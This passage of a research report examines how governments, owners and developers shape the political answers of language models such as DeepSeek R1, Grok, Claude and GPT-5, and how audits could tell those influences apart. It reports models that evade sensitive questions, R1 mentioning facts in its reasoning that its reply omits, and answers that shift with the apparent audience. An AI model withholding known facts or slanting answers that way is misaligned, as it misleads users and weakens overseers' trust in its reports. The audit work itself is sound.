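State media may explain the language differences, but people who write in Chinese may also think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state does. The experiment with Llama 2 helps separate these explanations, because scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese news on the same subjects and dates.

### Differences between countries and between companies

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) had each model describe a large number of well-known political figures, rather than asking for its political opinions. They did this in all six official languages of the United Nations and analysed how favourable the descriptions were. The moral judgements differed between models from different regions, and the same model's judgements could change with the language.

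Models from different companies in the same country also differed. American models varied significantly on progressive values, and the Chinese models fell into two groups, one aimed at international users and the other at domestic users. American developers all work under the same federal government, so the differences among their models must come largely from their own choices of data and post-training. So a gap between an American and a Chinese model is weak evidence of state influence if it is no bigger than the usual gap between two American models.

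*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same Ghent University group, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia for missing information. The researchers counted outright refusals separately from answers that left out or played down important facts. Every country's models did some of this, but mostly in ways that suited the developer's audience at home. A developer would do this to satisfy its government, but might also do it to avoid offending its largest group of customers.

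### DeepSeek R1 as a worked case

These causes are easiest to separate in DeepSeek's R1, because anyone can use the company's own service, run a downloaded copy or retrain the model.

Even the number of refusals depends on how refusal is defined. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* lists questions that R1 would not answer properly. By contrast, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only 12 of the 646 sensitive topics submitted to DeepSeek produced an error message or an empty reply, but that count excludes the many evasive answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies, and on sensitive topics the reasoning and the reply often did not match. When R1 mentions a fact in its reasoning but omits it from the reply, gaps in its training text cannot explain the omission.

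Researchers usually look for the effect of training text by asking a model the same question in two languages. A difference between the answers is weak evidence on its own, because a developer worried about Chinese regulators may train its model to be more careful in Chinese, which would produce the same gap as biased Chinese text. Models' answers also seem to vary with the apparent audience. When Ozerov told some models that a company in a particular country was using them, their answers were generally less favourable to China if the company was American.

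Not every study finds a language gap. The ratings company NewsGuard tested five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* identifies the chatbots as those of Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent. In English they repeated the claims 40 per cent of the time and gave no answer 20 per cent of the time, and the results in Mandarin were nearly identical. But with only ten claims, one different answer moves a chatbot's score by ten points. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows how much small samples can mislead. On eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to have a gap of 88 percentage points between its treatment of Chinese political topics and other topics. On 32 questions the gap was 9 points, and one DeepSeek model's 75-point gap disappeared.

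Changing the place in a question gives cleaner results than changing the language. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set them in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in two invented towns, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused the Chinese version substantially more often. They also refused requests to organise people more readily than requests to criticise the government, even when the request was for a pro-government rally. General caution would not explain this pattern, which closely resembles how Chinese censors treat social media posts.

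Liu and colleagues also estimated that the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this result was not robust. About a quarter of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" give an estimate at least that large. Leaving out two permissive American models reduced the estimate to −0.9 points. Comparisons between countries often use this few models.

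Tests of R1 without DeepSeek's own filters and prompts have given mixed results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed significantly from those of the other models, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not show the difference, which suggests a control outside the model. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and still found party narratives. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's refusals carried over to smaller models trained on its answers. DeepSeek probably uses controls both outside and inside the model, and the balance may differ between versions.

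The effect of post-training is easiest to see by comparing models built from the same base, such as DeepSeek's V3, R1 and R1-0528. The research group SpeechMap put 50 sensitive questions to each of them. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent, R1 to 30 per cent and R1-0528 to 2 per cent, according to China Media Project (2025). All three had the same original training text, so the fall must come from something DeepSeek changed afterwards. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1, so the company had not simply made the model more restrictive overall.

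Others have altered R1. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, which it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a stricter version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. But Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the official slant, and Ozerov saw it return in some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

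Researchers can also look inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in versions of R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to support for Chinese government positions. The paper uses 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how changing that pattern affects the answers. This method can locate a slant in the parameters, but it can't show whether the slant came from an official, an engineer or a newspaper.

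### American models and the July 2025 order

There seems to be no good public test of whether President Trump's order on "woke AI" changed American models. A before-and-after audit would put the same questions to model versions from spring 2025 and spring 2026. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) could supply an early baseline, but it covers only a period before the order.

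An audit could test the order's effect by comparing topics it mentions with topics it doesn't. The order objects to diversity programmes and to changing the race or sex of historical figures, but it doesn't mention gun control. If answers on the first two changed after July 2025 and answers on gun control stayed the same, the order would be a more likely cause. Timing alone would not be enough evidence, because developers were already trying to make their models more even-handed and newer models differ in many other ways.

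Comparing government and public versions is harder because only national security customers can use products such as Claude Gov. Civilian officials could make part of the comparison by asking each model on their USAi site and its public version the same 500 questions, then publishing the differences in their answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that political bias in models' answers can be measured. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks whether each answer offers the chatbot's own political opinion, covers only one side, refuses without good reason, or dismisses or inflames the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors.

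Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A model does well if it helps equally with both. Anthropic gave Claude a score of 94 per cent (Fortune, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent, Grok 4 96 per cent, GPT-5 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent.

Both companies tested their own products, although Anthropic released its test so that others could run it. A more basic limit is that the tests measure equal treatment rather than accuracy, so a model that became equally vague about a true claim and a false one would keep its score. If chatbots began calling the 2020 election result disputed because officials wanted them to, such a test might not detect the change, or might even give them a higher score.

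### An owner's influence on Grok

The clearest changes in an American model's politics during 2025 came from inside the company that developed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

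Nobody has produced evidence that the government asked for either change. The Department of Defense announced its award to xAI less than a week after the July episode, so the award did not cause the episode, nor did the episode stop xAI from receiving it. But Musk owned xAI and was still working for the Trump administration in May, days after the administration had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. An audit that found Grok moving towards the administration's views that spring could not have shown whether an official, the owner or an employee was responsible.

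Grok is also an example of a crude intervention. Users noticed it within hours because the chatbot raised the subject when nobody had asked about it. DeepSeek's changes took months and appeared mainly in Chinese, and measuring them required repeated tests with the same questions.

### Favoured and unfavoured firms under one government

None of these studies set out to compare favoured firms with similar unfavoured ones, so none can show that selection caused a model's slant.

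China Media Project comes closest to testing the effect of state pressure, because it links changes in DeepSeek's models to the company's rise in official favour. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier on 20 January 2025 and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services. China Media Project argues that this made political compliance more pressing for the company, and the next versions were more evasive.

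The dates support only part of that argument. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Liang met the premier, so the fall in complete answers from 52 to 30 per cent had already happened by then. The fall from 30 to 2 per cent came afterwards, but Pan and Xu also describe a national campaign against the misuse of AI, which the Cyberspace Administration began in April 2025 and during which BaiChuan and other companies tightened their filters. Without a second firm for comparison, we cannot tell how much DeepSeek would have tightened its filters anyway. DeepSeek had also become famous, which would have attracted officials' attention even if they had given it nothing.

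Some studies happen to include both members of China's "national team", the companies that officials picked between 2017 and 2019, and companies outside it.

| Test in Chinese | On the national team | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (Pan and Xu) | Baidu 32% | BaiChuan 60%, DeepSeek 36%, ChatGLM 10% |
| Answers framed as propaganda (*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*) | Alibaba 94% | DeepSeek 78%, Zhipu 0% |

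There is no consistent pattern. In Ozerov's chart, Alibaba and Tencent are near the pro-China end, but Xiaomi, another member of the team, ranks below all the other Chinese developers. Membership brought these firms fairly little, so any effect may be small, and differences in their size, customers and the age of their models could easily hide it. The figures do show that a Chinese developer can be heavily censored without having been a champion.

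The American figures also can't show whether state pressure affects what models say. On Anthropic's test, the four companies with 2025 defence awards all scored well above Meta, which had none. But Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before any of the awards.

A proper test would subtract the change common to all firms. Suppose two developers' models each fully answer 50 per cent of a set of questions. The government then backs one developer, and a year later its model fully answers 20 per cent and the other developer's model 30 per cent. The rival's rate fell by 20 points without government backing, so selection can explain about 10 points of the favoured firm's 30-point drop. The test would need several firms on each side to rule out chance.

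South Korea's contest would suit this design because it has named winners and losers, fixed decision dates and open-weight models. But the Korean ministry has shown no interest in how models answer political questions, so finding no effect there would be weak evidence about governments that have shown such an interest.

In China, researchers could look for changes in DeepSeek's answers after state investors bought into the company in 2026. They would have to look mainly at new topics or other languages, because R1-0528 was already giving almost no complete answers in Chinese a year earlier. The English answers may also have little room to become more pro-China. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by April 2026, before the first of those investments, and it ranks as the most pro-China of nine models in both Chinese and English on Waight and colleagues' site.
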